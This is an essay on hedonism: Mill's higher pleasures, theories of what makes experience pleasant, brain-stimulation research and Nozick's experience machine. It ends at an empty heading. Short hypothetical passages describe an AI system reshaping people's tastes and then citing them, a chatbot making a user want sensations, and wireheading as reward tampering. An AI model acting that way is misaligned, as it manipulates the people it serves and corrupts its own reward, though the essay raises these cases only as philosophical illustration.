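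Fletcher meets the charge of inconsistency more directly. He argues only that Moore failed to show that qualitative hedonism contradicts itself, not that it is true. He suggests that quality may belong to the pleasure itself, as intensity does. A hedonist could then say that a higher pleasure is better without saying that it is more of a pleasure. He also suggests using Moore's own idea of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that a pleasure is worth 5 and that the use of any faculty is worth 0 by itself. The pleasure combined with the use of a lower faculty is worth 5, but combined with the use of a higher faculty it is worth 10.

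The organic-unity view is consistent, but it is hard to call it hedonism. Bramble's definition implies that two beings who feel the same pleasures and pains have lived equally well. Yet on this view, someone could be better off than another person who feels exactly the same pleasure, because she got hers by using her intellect. Fletcher's other suggestion, that quality is part of what a pleasure is like for the person who feels it, fits the definition, because people with the same pleasures then also have pleasures of the same quality. But it gives up the idea that a pleasure is good only because it is pleasant.

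Saunders thinks the remaining dispute is mostly verbal. Someone can think a Toyota is a better car than a Hyundai without thinking it is more of a car. Mill can likewise say that nobility makes a pleasure better, and that only pleasures make a life better, since nobility without pleasure adds nothing. But the comparison fails to support Mill. We can say why one car or wine is better than another because we want cars for things like speed or comfort, and wine for flavours that please us. If pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake, nothing further could make one pleasure better than another of the same amount. Mill can insist without contradiction that some pleasures just are better, but he then has no hedonist reason to give. If the reason is nobility, his critics can fairly ask why nobility should matter only when someone is enjoying it.

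### Testing the judges

Even if Mill's doctrine is consistent, it depends on what the judges prefer, and two recent critics, Kristin Schaupp and Michael Hauskeller, doubt that judges prefer what Mill thought they would. Schaupp observes that most people wouldn't give up chocolate for any amount of reading, and Hauskeller says most wouldn't give up sex for any amount of opera. If refusing to give up one pleasure for any amount of another shows that the first is vastly superior, then chocolate is vastly superior to reading. But many of the same people would also refuse to give up reading for any amount of chocolate, so each pleasure would be vastly superior to the other, which is impossible.

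Saunders attributes the problem to most people's desire for variety. Someone who refuses to give up a pleasure may only be refusing a life without it. A fair test has to ask the judges to choose between an amount of one pleasure and an amount of the other, with everything else in their lives unchanged. This answers the chocolate example, but it also weakens Mill's evidence. He pointed to people who refuse to become fools or animals, and becoming a fool means losing a whole range of pleasures at once. Saunders admits that Mill was perhaps mistaken to move from comparing two pleasures to comparing two ways of living. He also rejects Hauskeller's assumption that sex must be a lower pleasure. Sex within a long and loving relationship may engage higher faculties that a one-night stand doesn't, and nothing in Mill's text sorts all pleasures into two fixed groups.

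Mill knew that people who can enjoy the higher pleasures often choose the lower ones. His first explanation is that temptation leads them to take the nearer good even though they know it is less valuable. He adds that people do the same when choosing between bodily pleasures, as when they eat or drink in ways that ruin their health. This explanation fits someone who regrets watching television until two, but not someone who was tired, chose the television and has no regrets.

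Mill has a different explanation for why some people settle into lower pleasures for good. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies in most young people if their work and company don't keep it in use. When they later devote themselves to lower pleasures, they aren't choosing them over higher ones, because they can no longer enjoy the higher ones. He doubts that anyone who stayed equally able to enjoy both has ever calmly and knowingly preferred the lower.

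If we treat a calm preference for the lower pleasure as proof that a judge has lost the capacity for the higher one, no judge could ever count against Mill. But he also names causes of this loss, including lack of time and opportunity, and we can check these. We could take former novel readers who now only watch television, give them free time and friends who read, and see whether they come to enjoy novels again and what they then choose. We would have to measure their enjoyment of novels separately from their preference. If a good number came to enjoy novels as much as they ever had and still chose television without regret, Mill would be wrong.

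People may also lose the capacity for lower pleasures. Someone who has spent thirty years on difficult music may find pop songs unbearable, and by Mill's own condition she cannot judge between them, since she is no longer equally capable of enjoying both. The same doubt applies to Mill's claim that Socrates knows both sides. Socrates has eaten, drunk and laughed, but only as a philosopher, so he has never known what it is like to enjoy a joke as the fool does.

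The charge that the test is elitist is weaker. Mill thought that everyone born in a civilised country could inherit a cultivated mind, and he blamed wretched education and social arrangements for the fact that they did not. He wanted more people to be qualified to judge. Still, if people have to be educated before they can judge, their education may also teach them what to admire. Mill tells the judges to ignore moral obligation, and then explains their preference by a sense of dignity. If a woman turns down the fool's life because she thinks it is beneath her, her choice shows that she values dignity, but it is no evidence that the life would be less pleasant. Mill's answer is that dignity is an essential part of happiness for those who feel it strongly. If he means that living with dignity pleases them, then its value again depends on the amount of pleasure it gives.

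Su argues that ordinary choices can't settle what judges prefer if people trade quality against quantity. Someone who watches television instead of going to a concert may think the concert offers the better kind of pleasure but expect much more pleasure from television. Unless an experiment separately measures how much pleasure each person got, their choices are compatible with both Mill's view and Bentham's.

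Su hopes for more from neuroscience, citing work by Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach which indicates that the brain processes the pleasures of taste and of winning money in different areas. Everybody agrees that these are different experiences, but Mill needs the pleasure itself to differ. Berridge and Kringelbach have also described overlapping brain networks that respond to food, sex, drugs, music and friends, which fits better with a single kind of pleasure that has many sources. This overlap doesn't support Mill's view, though it doesn't refute it either, since two feelings might differ in ways that brain scans can't yet detect.

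Mill calls the verdict of perfect judges final, but he doesn't say whether it is evidence that a pleasure is better or is what makes it better. Roger Crisp and Saunders both take it to be evidence. We normally suppose that good judges, such as wine tasters, prefer something because they see that it is better. But then there must be something they see, and Hauskeller complains that Mill's "quality" is only a placeholder for it.

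Brännmark explores the possibility that the judges' preference is part of what makes a pleasure valuable. He distinguishes the theory that the satisfaction of a person's preference is good from the theory that the thing she prefers is good. If competent people ultimately want pleasure, and want some pleasures more than others, the second theory implies that pleasure is the good and that some pleasures are better. This offers a way out of the dilemma, because the judges' preference is enough to make a pleasure higher, even if it contains no more pleasure and is not mixed with some second good.

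The drawback is that hedonism then depends on what the judges happen to want. If they wanted knowledge for its own sake, whether or not they enjoyed it, knowledge would be good in itself by the same reasoning. Brännmark accepts that it is an open question how many kinds of thing would pass.

The judges' tastes can also change. Suppose that an AI system that followed Mill gradually trained most people out of their love of poetry, while leaving them able to enjoy it a little. If the judges' verdict is only evidence of which pleasures are better, the system has made them less reliable judges, and poetry is as good as it was. If the verdict is what makes a pleasure better, poetry has become a lower pleasure, and the system can cite the majority's preference as support. Brännmark could reply that only informed and carefully considered preferences count. But people can carefully consider a preference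 that someone else instilled in them, so he would also have to say which influences disqualify a judge.

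## What makes an experience pleasant, from Sidgwick to now

Bentham added pleasures together and Mill asked judges to rank them, so both assumed that we know what makes an experience a pleasure. This is surprisingly hard to say. A hot bath, finally understanding a proof, a good joke, and an evening spent crying with a sister over a parent's death can all be pleasant, yet it isn't obvious that they feel alike in any way. The bath warms the skin, understanding the proof has no location in the body, the joke is over in a second, and the shared grief hurts even if it is also a comfort. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. Hedonists have to solve it because they claim that a single thing is good for people. If pleasures have nothing in common, "pleasure" is only a name for a list of different experiences, and hedonists have to explain why some experiences are on the list and others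 aren't.

In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Sidgwick began with two contemporaries who had defined pleasure by its effect on action. Herbert Spencer called it a feeling that we try to bring into consciousness and keep there, and Alexander Bain identified it with motive power. Sidgwick replied that how strongly a feeling moves us is a poor measure of how pleasant it is. A man resting in a warm bath feels no push to do anything, though he would resist anyone who tried to get him out. Exciting pleasures move people more than their pleasantness warrants. We struggle to stop being tickled, although Sidgwick found it at most slightly painful.

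He then asked whether pleasure might be a simple quality like sweetness, which we notice in different degrees but can't define. Looking over his pleasures, from the coarsest to the most refined, he found no such quality. The only thing he could find in common was that the person having the feeling takes it to be desirable. So he defined pleasure as a feeling that an intelligent being, while having it, at least implicitly apprehends as desirable, considered merely as a feeling. This definition led him to side with Mill's critics. He argued that when people prefer a nobler but less pleasant experience, they prefer something about the circumstances in which the feeling arises, which others can judge just as well.

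The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that under Sidgwick's definition, a creature that can't apprehend anything as desirable could have no pleasure. That might mean newborn babies and dogs feel none. Many philosophers have accepted Sidgwick's report that he found no feeling common to all pleasures, but not his definition.

### A common feeling or a common dimension

According to felt-quality theories, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. G. E. Moore held the simplest version, on which pleasure is a distinct feeling that other experiences cause. On his view, a warm bath causes a sensation of warmth and also a feeling of pleasure, and a joke causes that same feeling of pleasure. In 1930, C. D. Broad instead described pleasantness as a tone that belongs to the warm sensation itself, one that we "cannot define but are perfectly acquainted with".

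The best argument that pleasantness is a matter of feeling is that two experiences that feel exactly the same can't differ in how pleasant they are. Pallies and Dietz illustrate this in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure* with a man called Bob, who loses his job, walks home through freezing rain, breaks a toe, and cries himself to sleep after his girlfriend leaves him. Suppose that Twin Bob's day feels just like Bob's from the inside, down to the thoughts about being a fraud. It makes no sense to say that Twin Bob had a lovely day, and if pleasantness is a matter of feeling, we can see why.

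The main objection to the distinctive feeling theory is that people look for a feeling common to all pleasures and don't find one. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, writes that "there simply is no such feeling". Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, defends the theory, which he calls "perennially unfashionable", against this objection. His work on unnoticed experiences gives the defence some support, because if people can fail to notice a whining refrigerator, they could also overlook something present in all their pleasures. This weakens the evidence against a common feeling, but a defender still needs evidence that there is one. Bramble has also described a version with many distinctive feelings of pleasure, related to one another as colours are. Red and blue are both colours, and nobody expects them to share some further ingredient.

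Shelly Kagan compared pleasantness with loudness. A violin and a passing lorry have no component sound in common, and nobody can hear loudness by itself or remove it and leave the note. Yet both are loud to some degree, and we can say which is louder. In the same way, a bath and a joke might have no ingredient in common but both be pleasant to some degree. Roger Crisp similarly treats feeling good as a general property that takes many specific forms, just as scarlet and navy are specific ways of being coloured. Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* develops the idea under the name "dimensionalism", which treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. This explains how a hedonist can weigh a pleasure against a pain, which is difficult if they are unrelated feelings.

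The comparison with loudness shows that our inability to isolate a common feeling is a bad reason to reject felt-quality theories. Lin (2020), in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, goes further and argues that these theories survive even an especially serious version of the heterogeneity problem, which earlier replies do not solve. But someone who ranks the joke above the bath may be comparing how much she liked them, which is a matter of her attitude. The comparison with loudness gives us no way to tell whether she is doing that or comparing a feeling they share.

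Another objection would apply even if everyone could find the feeling. In his encyclopedia entry, Heathwood imagines a creature that has the supposed feeling of pleasure without being at all attracted to it, and the supposed feeling of pain without being at all bothered by it. The theory implies that this creature is enjoying itself when it has the first feeling and suffering when it has the second, which seems wrong.

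### Wanting a feeling while it lasts

Attitude theories hold that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it or likes it. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue. This doesn't fit every pleasure, since someone can enjoy a punchline, or the scent of flowers while passing a garden, without wanting it to continue. In 1984, Derek Parfit dropped the requirement that the person want the experience to continue. On his view, people want every pleasure while they are experiencing it, and a pleasure is greater the more they want it.

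Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, reaches an exact definition by correcting simpler ones. For a sensation to be a pleasure, the person must want it for its own sake. Someone cleaning a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not pleasant. The person must also want the actual sensation while feeling it, not just a sensation of that kind. A man may long, for its own sake, for the taste of a sugary cereal he loved as a child. If he finds a box and gets exactly that taste, he may still find it awful and not want it once it is in his mouth.

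Heathwood holds that a sensation is pleasant at a given time if and only if the person having it then wants that very sensation to be occurring, for its own sake. It is unpleasant if she wants it, in the same way, not to be occurring. He uses "want" to mean only that she favours it, as if giving it a mental thumbs-up. Neuroscientists use "wanting" differently, for the drive to get something, which can be strong even when the enjoyment is slight. Some philosophers, including Thomas Aquinas, have held that we can't want what we already have. Heathwood answers with the example of a miser whose dirty car is standing in the rain. A neighbour assumes the miser wishes it were in the garage, but he wants it right where it is.

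On this theory, the four experiences are pleasant because the person favours each one while it lasts, so they need not share a common feeling. The theory also explains why pleasure has an opposite. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo feel different, but neither is the opposite of the other, and it would be puzzling if pleasure and pain were opposites just because of how they feel. Wanting something and wanting it not to happen are clearly opposites. Desires of both kinds vary in strength, so the theory also lets hedonists compare pleasures with pains.

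The definition covers only sensations, and understanding a proof may not involve a sensation. Heathwood also points out that he can be pleased that his baseball team won without feeling anything pleasant. He hopes to explain that kind of pleasure by desire too, whereas Feldman based a theory of well-being on it.

Critics have looked for sensations that people want for their own sake but don't enjoy. Feldman describes a scientist who makes himself dizzy for his research and gradually comes to want the dizziness for itself, though it may be no more pleasant than before. Heathwood replies that anyone who favours the feeling for no further reason likes it and so finds it pleasant, and that we resist this conclusion because we dislike dizziness ourselves. Heathwood's mother, who finds spicy food painful, would make the same mistake if she denied that he enjoys his vindaloo. L. W. Sumner describes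 someone who is glad to have pins and needles because the feeling is interesting. Heathwood answers that she wants the feeling because it is interesting, so she doesn't want it for its own sake.

### Which explains which

That answer creates a difficulty for Heathwood, because people also give a reason for wanting to stay in the bath, namely that it's pleasant. If giving a reason shows that a person doesn't want a feeling for its own sake, then the bather doesn't want hers for its own sake either, and the attitude theory implies that the bath isn't pleasant. This is one form of the order-of-explanation objection. Most people would say that we want a sensation because it is pleasant, whereas attitude theories imply that it is pleasant because we want it.

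Heathwood distinguishes what we want beforehand from what we want at the time. On his theory, a man who orders a beer because he will find the taste pleasant is ordering it because he will want the taste when he gets it. This makes sense and accounts for much of what people ordinarily say. But the theory also implies that, once he is drinking the beer, the taste is pleasant only because he wants it. Heathwood admits that this is less intuitive, but argues that it is a minor drawback. It commits him to claims that are easy to believe, such as that the sensations of Jack's massage would not have been pleasant if Jack hadn't wanted to feel them.

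Heathwood needs his claim about Jack's massage to hold when the massage feels exactly the same and only the wanting changes. The case is then like Twin Bob's, and the claim is much harder to accept. It seems plausible partly because we naturally suppose that a Jack who didn't want the massage would have felt something different, such as irritation, and a felt-quality theorist can agree with that. The same problem affects Heathwood's treatment of pins and needles. He can say that "because it is interesting" is a real reason and "because it is pleasant" is not, but only if being pleasant is just being wanted, which is the point in dispute.

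An attitude theorist could say that favouring something always involves a feeling, perhaps of attraction. Twin Bob would then be impossible, because a man who favoured his day would feel different from Bob. Pallies and Dietz reply that all pleasures would then share a feeling, so the heterogeneity problem would count as much against this theory as against Moore's. If the attitude theorist says that there are several feelings of attraction that don't resemble each other, the felt-quality theorist can say the same about feelings of pleasure. So attitude theorists must either accept that Twin Bob could have had a lovely day or give up their main objection to their rivals.

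On a compromise view, called a hybrid theory, pleasant feelings differ greatly from one another but are alike in that each tends to make the person having it want it. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, by Pallies, concludes that such theories avoid most of the difficulties facing the others. They fit the bath, the proof, the joke and the shared grief better than theories that posit a single feeling of pleasure, and they allow that the bather wants to stay because of how the bath feels. They have trouble, though, if exactly the same feeling could attract one person and repel another. Either the feeling is pleasant for only one of them, which brings back the Twin Bob problem, or it is pleasant for someone who can't stand it.

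Another objection concerns pleasures that seem to involve no attitude. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had a patient who lost his sense of smell after a head injury. The man had never given smell a thought, but he now found his whole world poorer and realised that the smells of people, books and the spring had been a background pleasure. Bramble argues that people can't have attitudes towards sensations they are entirely unaware of, so attitude theories can't account for pleasures like these. Heathwood (2017), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, replies that the patient was weakly aware of the smells, because he noticed when they stopped, and that this is enough for him to have had an attitude towards them. Bramble (2020), in *Unknown pleasures*, rejects this reply and a different one from Feldman. Noticing that something has stopped does show that it was part of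 experience. It is less clear whether it shows that the patient had favoured the smells for years, or only that he would have favoured them if he had paid attention.

*Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (2025) raises the objection that an attitude is always about something, but a person can wake up in a cheerful mood about nothing in particular. Attitude theorists can reply that she is pleased with things in general, but that is a strange description of the blissful states some people reach in meditation. The objection is strongest against theories on which pleasure is being pleased about something. Heathwood's theory needs only that the person favours the blissful feeling itself, although it is doubtful that a meditator with an empty mind favours anything.

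Representationalism is a leading theory of consciousness on which what an experience is like depends on what it represents. Kinakin, in *Why representationalists can’t be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that anyone who accepts it can't also explain why experiences feel good or bad by appealing to desires about them. Attitude theorists can respond by rejecting representationalism, so the argument mainly makes their view less attractive.

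### Enjoyment as absorption

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that people had looked for a feeling of pleasure, and failed to find one, because they mistook pleasure for a sensation. In 1954 he argued that pleasure isn't a sensation because every sensation has a felt location, as the pain of a stubbed toe is in the toe, and pleasure has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that felt-quality theorists can accept this, since pleasure could be a matter of feeling without being a sensation like an ache.

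Ryle thought that a man who enjoys digging is digging wholeheartedly, absorbed in it and not wanting to do anything else, rather than digging and also having a pleasant glow. He pointed out that a tickle can distract someone from a conversation, but his enjoyment of the conversation can't. The account works well for the proof and the joke. It also suggests why Sidgwick found nothing when he looked inward, since a person who examines her enjoyment has stopped attending to what she was enjoying. But a mother searching a crowd for her lost child is completely absorbed and wants to do nothing else, and she is not enjoying it. Someone can also enjoy a bath while thinking about her tax return.

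### Pain that does not bother the patient

Some patients who have taken morphine or had a prefrontal lobotomy (an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain) say they still feel their pain but no longer mind it. Aydede (2000) takes these cases to show that distress is one component of pain, separable from the sensation of where the pain is and what it is like.

The morphine case rules out only the idea that the sensation of pain is unpleasant by itself. Attitude theories fit the case, because the sensation seems to remain while the aversion and the suffering disappear together. But a felt-quality theorist can also explain it, by saying that an unpleasant feeling normally accompanies the sensation and that the morphine has removed it. The patient's experience as a whole has changed, so his case differs from Twin Bob's. Aydede himself describes pleasure as a felt reaction to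 sensations, neither a sensation nor a mere tendency to act. To decide between the theories, we would need a patient who had stopped suffering even though his experience was exactly the same as before, and it is hard to see what report could establish that.

The cases show that hedonists should be careful with the word "pain". If the patient doesn't mind his pain, it isn't clear that it makes his life go worse. Many unpleasant sensations also aren't pains. Heathwood imagines a torturer, Tina, who takes care never to cause pain. She makes her victims wear itchy wool that they can't scratch, feeds them rotten food until they are sick, and holds their heads under water. Everyone who thinks it wrong to inflict needless pain means to condemn her too. So unpleasantness is what matters for hedonism, and a machine instructed only to keep people free from pain could behave like Tina.

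### Reading a meter or knowing what someone wants

If pleasure is a feeling or a dimension of feeling, and each degree of it corresponds to some state of the brain, then an instrument like Edgeworth's hedonimeter could in principle measure how much pleasure a person is having without registering anything about her plans, tastes or opinions. Its makers would still have to calibrate it against what people say because, as Sidgwick held, only the person who has a feeling is directly aware of how pleasant it is, and only while she has it. The example of the refrigerator's owner shows that even she can miss something. If the instrument indicated misery and the person said she was fine, its makers would need some further reason to trust one over the other.

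If pleasure depends on an attitude, an instrument that measured only sensations could not measure pleasure, since the same burn of chilli might be a pleasure for Heathwood and a torment for his mother. One would have to know in some detail what the person wants. What she said she wanted beforehand is not enough, because she may be like the man with the cereal. What she does isn't enough either, because she may be like the man cleaning his cut, who wants the sting only for what it indicates. Desires presumably depend on the brain too, so an instrument for measuring them isn't impossible, but it would have to identify what a desire is about as well as how strong it is.

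If pleasures are about things, those things may also matter. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) extends the hybrid view of friendship to everything a person takes pleasure in, so that both the pleasure and the thing itself are good for her.

The two theories imply different methods for a chatbot instructed to make its user feel good. On a felt-quality theory, it has to change how the writer's evening feels, and it succeeds if it produces the right feeling, even if she is indifferent to it. On an attitude theory, producing a feeling she is indifferent to achieves nothing, but the chatbot can make a dull evening of chatting pleasant without changing the sensations, by getting her to want them for their own sake. An electrode could produce pleasure on either theory. On a felt-quality theory, its current must produce the feeling of pleasure, while on Heathwood's theory it can produce any sensation,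 provided that the writer wants that sensation for its own sake while it lasts.

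## Brain electrodes and the experience machine, from 1954

The belief that an electric current in the brain can produce pleasure comes from experiments on rats at McGill University in Montreal. In an account reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the psychologist James Olds explains that a group at Yale had found a place low in the brain where stimulation made an animal avoid whatever triggered it. He wanted to know whether animals would seek stimulation elsewhere in the brain. He and Peter Milner, a graduate student, aimed an electrode at an area that controls sleep, but missed. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds let the rat wander in an open space and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second pulses of current through the electrode. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last shock.

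The two men then tested rats in a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever that an animal can press. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), they reported that rats would press the lever for current to the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, and to some other regions. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* stresses that the rats' only reward was a brief pulse. When the experimenters switched the current off, the rats gradually stopped pressing. The best-known figures appear in a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, which says that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. That rate, more than one press a second, is a peak for some animals and comes from an article Olds wrote for *Scientific American* in 1956.

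Olds called that article "Pleasure centers in the brain". Two years earlier, he and Milner had written only of "positive reinforcement", which means that an animal does something more often because of what follows. A rat that presses more and more for current shows reinforcement by definition. That doesn't establish that the current feels good, but people with electrodes in their brains seemed able to say whether it did.

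### Patients with a button

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. His *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate several sites in their own brains and say what they felt. Stimulating some sites felt good, and one man compared the feeling to the approach of an orgasm. But the button he pressed most often made him feel he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing it because the memory never fully came. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate a site frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

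In 1972 Heath reported on a 24-year-old man, whom he called B-19, who stimulated his own brain as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff took the device away. Heath was using the stimulation to try to change the man's homosexuality, and as part of the treatment he arranged for a prostitute to have sex with the man in the laboratory. A psychiatric patient whose doctors regarded his desires as an illness could hardly give free consent to this treatment. Heath's patients also ran the risks of brain surgery with little prospect of benefit. The reports are poor evidence because Heath was questioning a handful of people with serious disorders, who depended on him and probably had some idea of what he hoped to hear.

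A later case is better documented. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensation. Her doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, but it also gave her erotic sensations. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Over two years, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she then demanded it back.

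Portenoy and colleagues concluded that deep brain stimulation can be addictive. One patient is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often, and her brain was already unusual, since its right side used less glucose than its left when the stimulator was off. It is also hard to describe her life as blissful. She felt erotic pleasure, but her compulsion was far stronger than that pleasure seems to explain.

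### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains cases like hers by distinguishing "liking", the enjoyment of a reward, from "wanting", the drive to get it. People usually want what they enjoy, but he and his colleagues have separated wanting from liking in animals.

Researchers can measure an animal's wanting by how hard it works for something. Berridge measures liking by facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies do much the same. When many scientists still thought the chemical messenger dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal, he and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of it in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube, yet they licked their lips as much as ever when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. In another experiment,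 mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their brain cells ran to a sweet reward faster than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of it.

In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein published the experiment most similar to Olds's. Electrical current to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes some rats eat voraciously, and rats will also press a lever to receive it. If the current made food more enjoyable, the rats should have licked their lips more at the taste of sugar while it was on. They did not, and if anything they gaped more, a sign of distaste. The current made them want food that they liked no better than before.

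This is strong evidence that the rats' eating does not reflect enjoyment, but weaker evidence about why they press the lever. A rat might enjoy the current itself without enjoying its food more, and its face might not show that. Still, wanting can explain the pressing without any pleasure. If each pulse creates an urge for the next, that would explain why rats stop pressing soon after the current fails and why they often need a free pulse before they start again. It would also explain why a woman might plead with her family to take the device away and then find she can't bear to be without it.

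So a high rate of pressing is weak evidence of pleasure on any theory of pleasure. If pleasure is a feeling, the urge can be strong while the feeling is faint. Heathwood explains pleasure as wanting the very sensation you are having, and a craving for the next pulse is a desire for something else. A hedonist can therefore say that the rats' lives may have been bad. But she couldn't give this reply about a future device that reliably produced enjoyment. Berridge has found small spots in the brain where an opioid drug makes rats lick their lips more at sugar, and at least some of Heath's patients said that the current felt good.

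### Smart's electrode user

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In stories Larry Niven published from 1969 onwards, a "wirehead" or "current addict" has a socket in the skull through which a small device feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre. One victim starves to death beside his wall socket, smiling. Writers on artificial intelligence later borrowed the word for machines that tamper with their own reward signals, or that might tamper with people's.

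The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already taken the idea seriously in the outline of utilitarian ethics he contributed to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He describes Olds and Milner's rats and imagines people who get their pleasures the same way, by working a switch connected to electrodes in their skulls. He supposes that such a person is contented and enjoys himself, then asks whether he is happy. Many people would hesitate to say that he is.

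Smart explains the hesitation by what the word "happy" means. To call someone happy is to say that he is contented and often enjoys himself, but also to express one's own contentment at the prospect of his being in that state, and of being in it oneself given the chance. Someone who finds the idea of life on the electrode repellent will therefore refuse to call its user happy, even if she agrees about everything he feels.

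This helps the hedonist, because if Smart is right, our reluctance to use the word reflects our own attitudes and is no evidence about how well the user's life is going for him. But Smart also allows that people's ultimate attitudes may differ, and that one person may value contentment alone while another cares what the contentment is about. He has no argument that the second person is mistaken. A hedonist needs one, since she claims that the user's life is good for him whatever others feel about it.

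### Nozick's offer

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined a device that offers more varied experiences than the electrode. "Superduper neuropsychologists" could stimulate your brain so that you would think and feel that you were writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you floated in a tank. You choose your experiences in advance, from a library based on other people's lives if you lack ideas, and once inside you believe they are really happening. In this first version, you come out briefly every two years to choose the next two years' experiences. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

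He thought not, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain way, and he thought that someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither courageous nor kind nor witty. He called plugging in a kind of suicide. Finally, the machine confines people to a world that other people have made, and many want contact with something deeper. He observed that both religious believers and users of psychedelic drugs claim to seek such contact.

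Nozick then imagined other machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wished to be, and a result machine would make any difference to the world that you would have made. He thought people would still be reluctant to use them, because they want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

As an objection to hedonism, the argument runs like this:

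1. A life in the machine would contain a greater balance of pleasure over pain than the life a person would otherwise have.
2. If hedonism is true, the life in the machine would therefore be better for that person.
3. Most people would not plug in.
4. The best explanation of their refusal is that the life in the machine would not be better for them.
5. So hedonism is probably false.

The argument applies to any theory on which only experiences matter to well-being. Premise 3 is a claim about what people choose, which surveys can test. Premise 4 links those choices to well-being, and it needs more support than Nozick gave it. People often do what is worse for them, out of love, duty, fear or habit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also points out that a majority can care about something that isn't good in itself, such as wealth. The argument therefore has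 to appeal to the best explanation of why people refuse the machine, and much of the later debate consists of rival explanations.

The experience machine also raises a problem for desire theory, a rival to hedonism that says a good life is one in which a person gets what she wants. On this view, the machine is bad for the many people who want reality but good for the few who would rather plug in. Desire theory therefore can't explain the feeling that the machine would be bad for everyone.

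### Keeping things as they are

Nozick was right that most people's first reaction is to refuse the machine. Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) reports a survey of first-year philosophy and marketing students in New Zealand. Of the 79 who answered Nozick's original question, 66, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. About 9 per cent of the refusers objected that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason consistent with hedonism. Nozick had already changed the offer in 1989 to a single choice for the rest of one's life.

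Some philosophers blame the refusals on status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people instead whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, tested this on undergraduates who had not studied philosophy, about 24 in each group. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked them to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life had been a computer program and offering to unplug them. Among students told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to return to reality. The figure was 13 per cent among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

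De Brigard concluded that people value the life they know, whether or not it is virtual. His samples were very small. A result of twelve out of 24 students is compatible with a true figure of anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. He also never asked his students Nozick's own question, so the comparison with the 84 per cent is between different groups on different occasions. The Monaco result is hard to explain with any theory that mentions only pleasure and reality, since the millionaire's life offers both and half the students still turned it down.

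Basil Smith, another philosopher, argued more charitably that people can rationally refuse to unplug, because starting life anew, as the stranger says they must, would mean losing their friends, family and home. Smith's explanation fits the Monaco result as well as De Brigard's does. It still gives hedonists some support, because people who won't leave a simulated family seem to care about relationships that they experience but that are not real.

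Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, and Weijers both point out a flaw in the reversed question. If people prefer the status quo, the reversal biases them towards the machine, just as the original question biases them against it. Weijers tried to remove this bias by describing a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and who had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other permanently. Weijers asked the students which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 42 out of 77 (about 55 per cent) chose the machine.

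That is a large change from the 16 per cent who would plug in under Nozick's question, but status quo bias accounts for only part of it. Weijers (2019) breaks down the change in slides for a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*. Rewriting the offer to remove irrelevant worries added 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and having the stranger's life already split between the machine and reality added 12 more. Even if the last two steps both work by reducing status quo bias, they explain 24 points, and 45 per cent of the students still chose reality for Boris after all three changes.

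### Distrusting the machine

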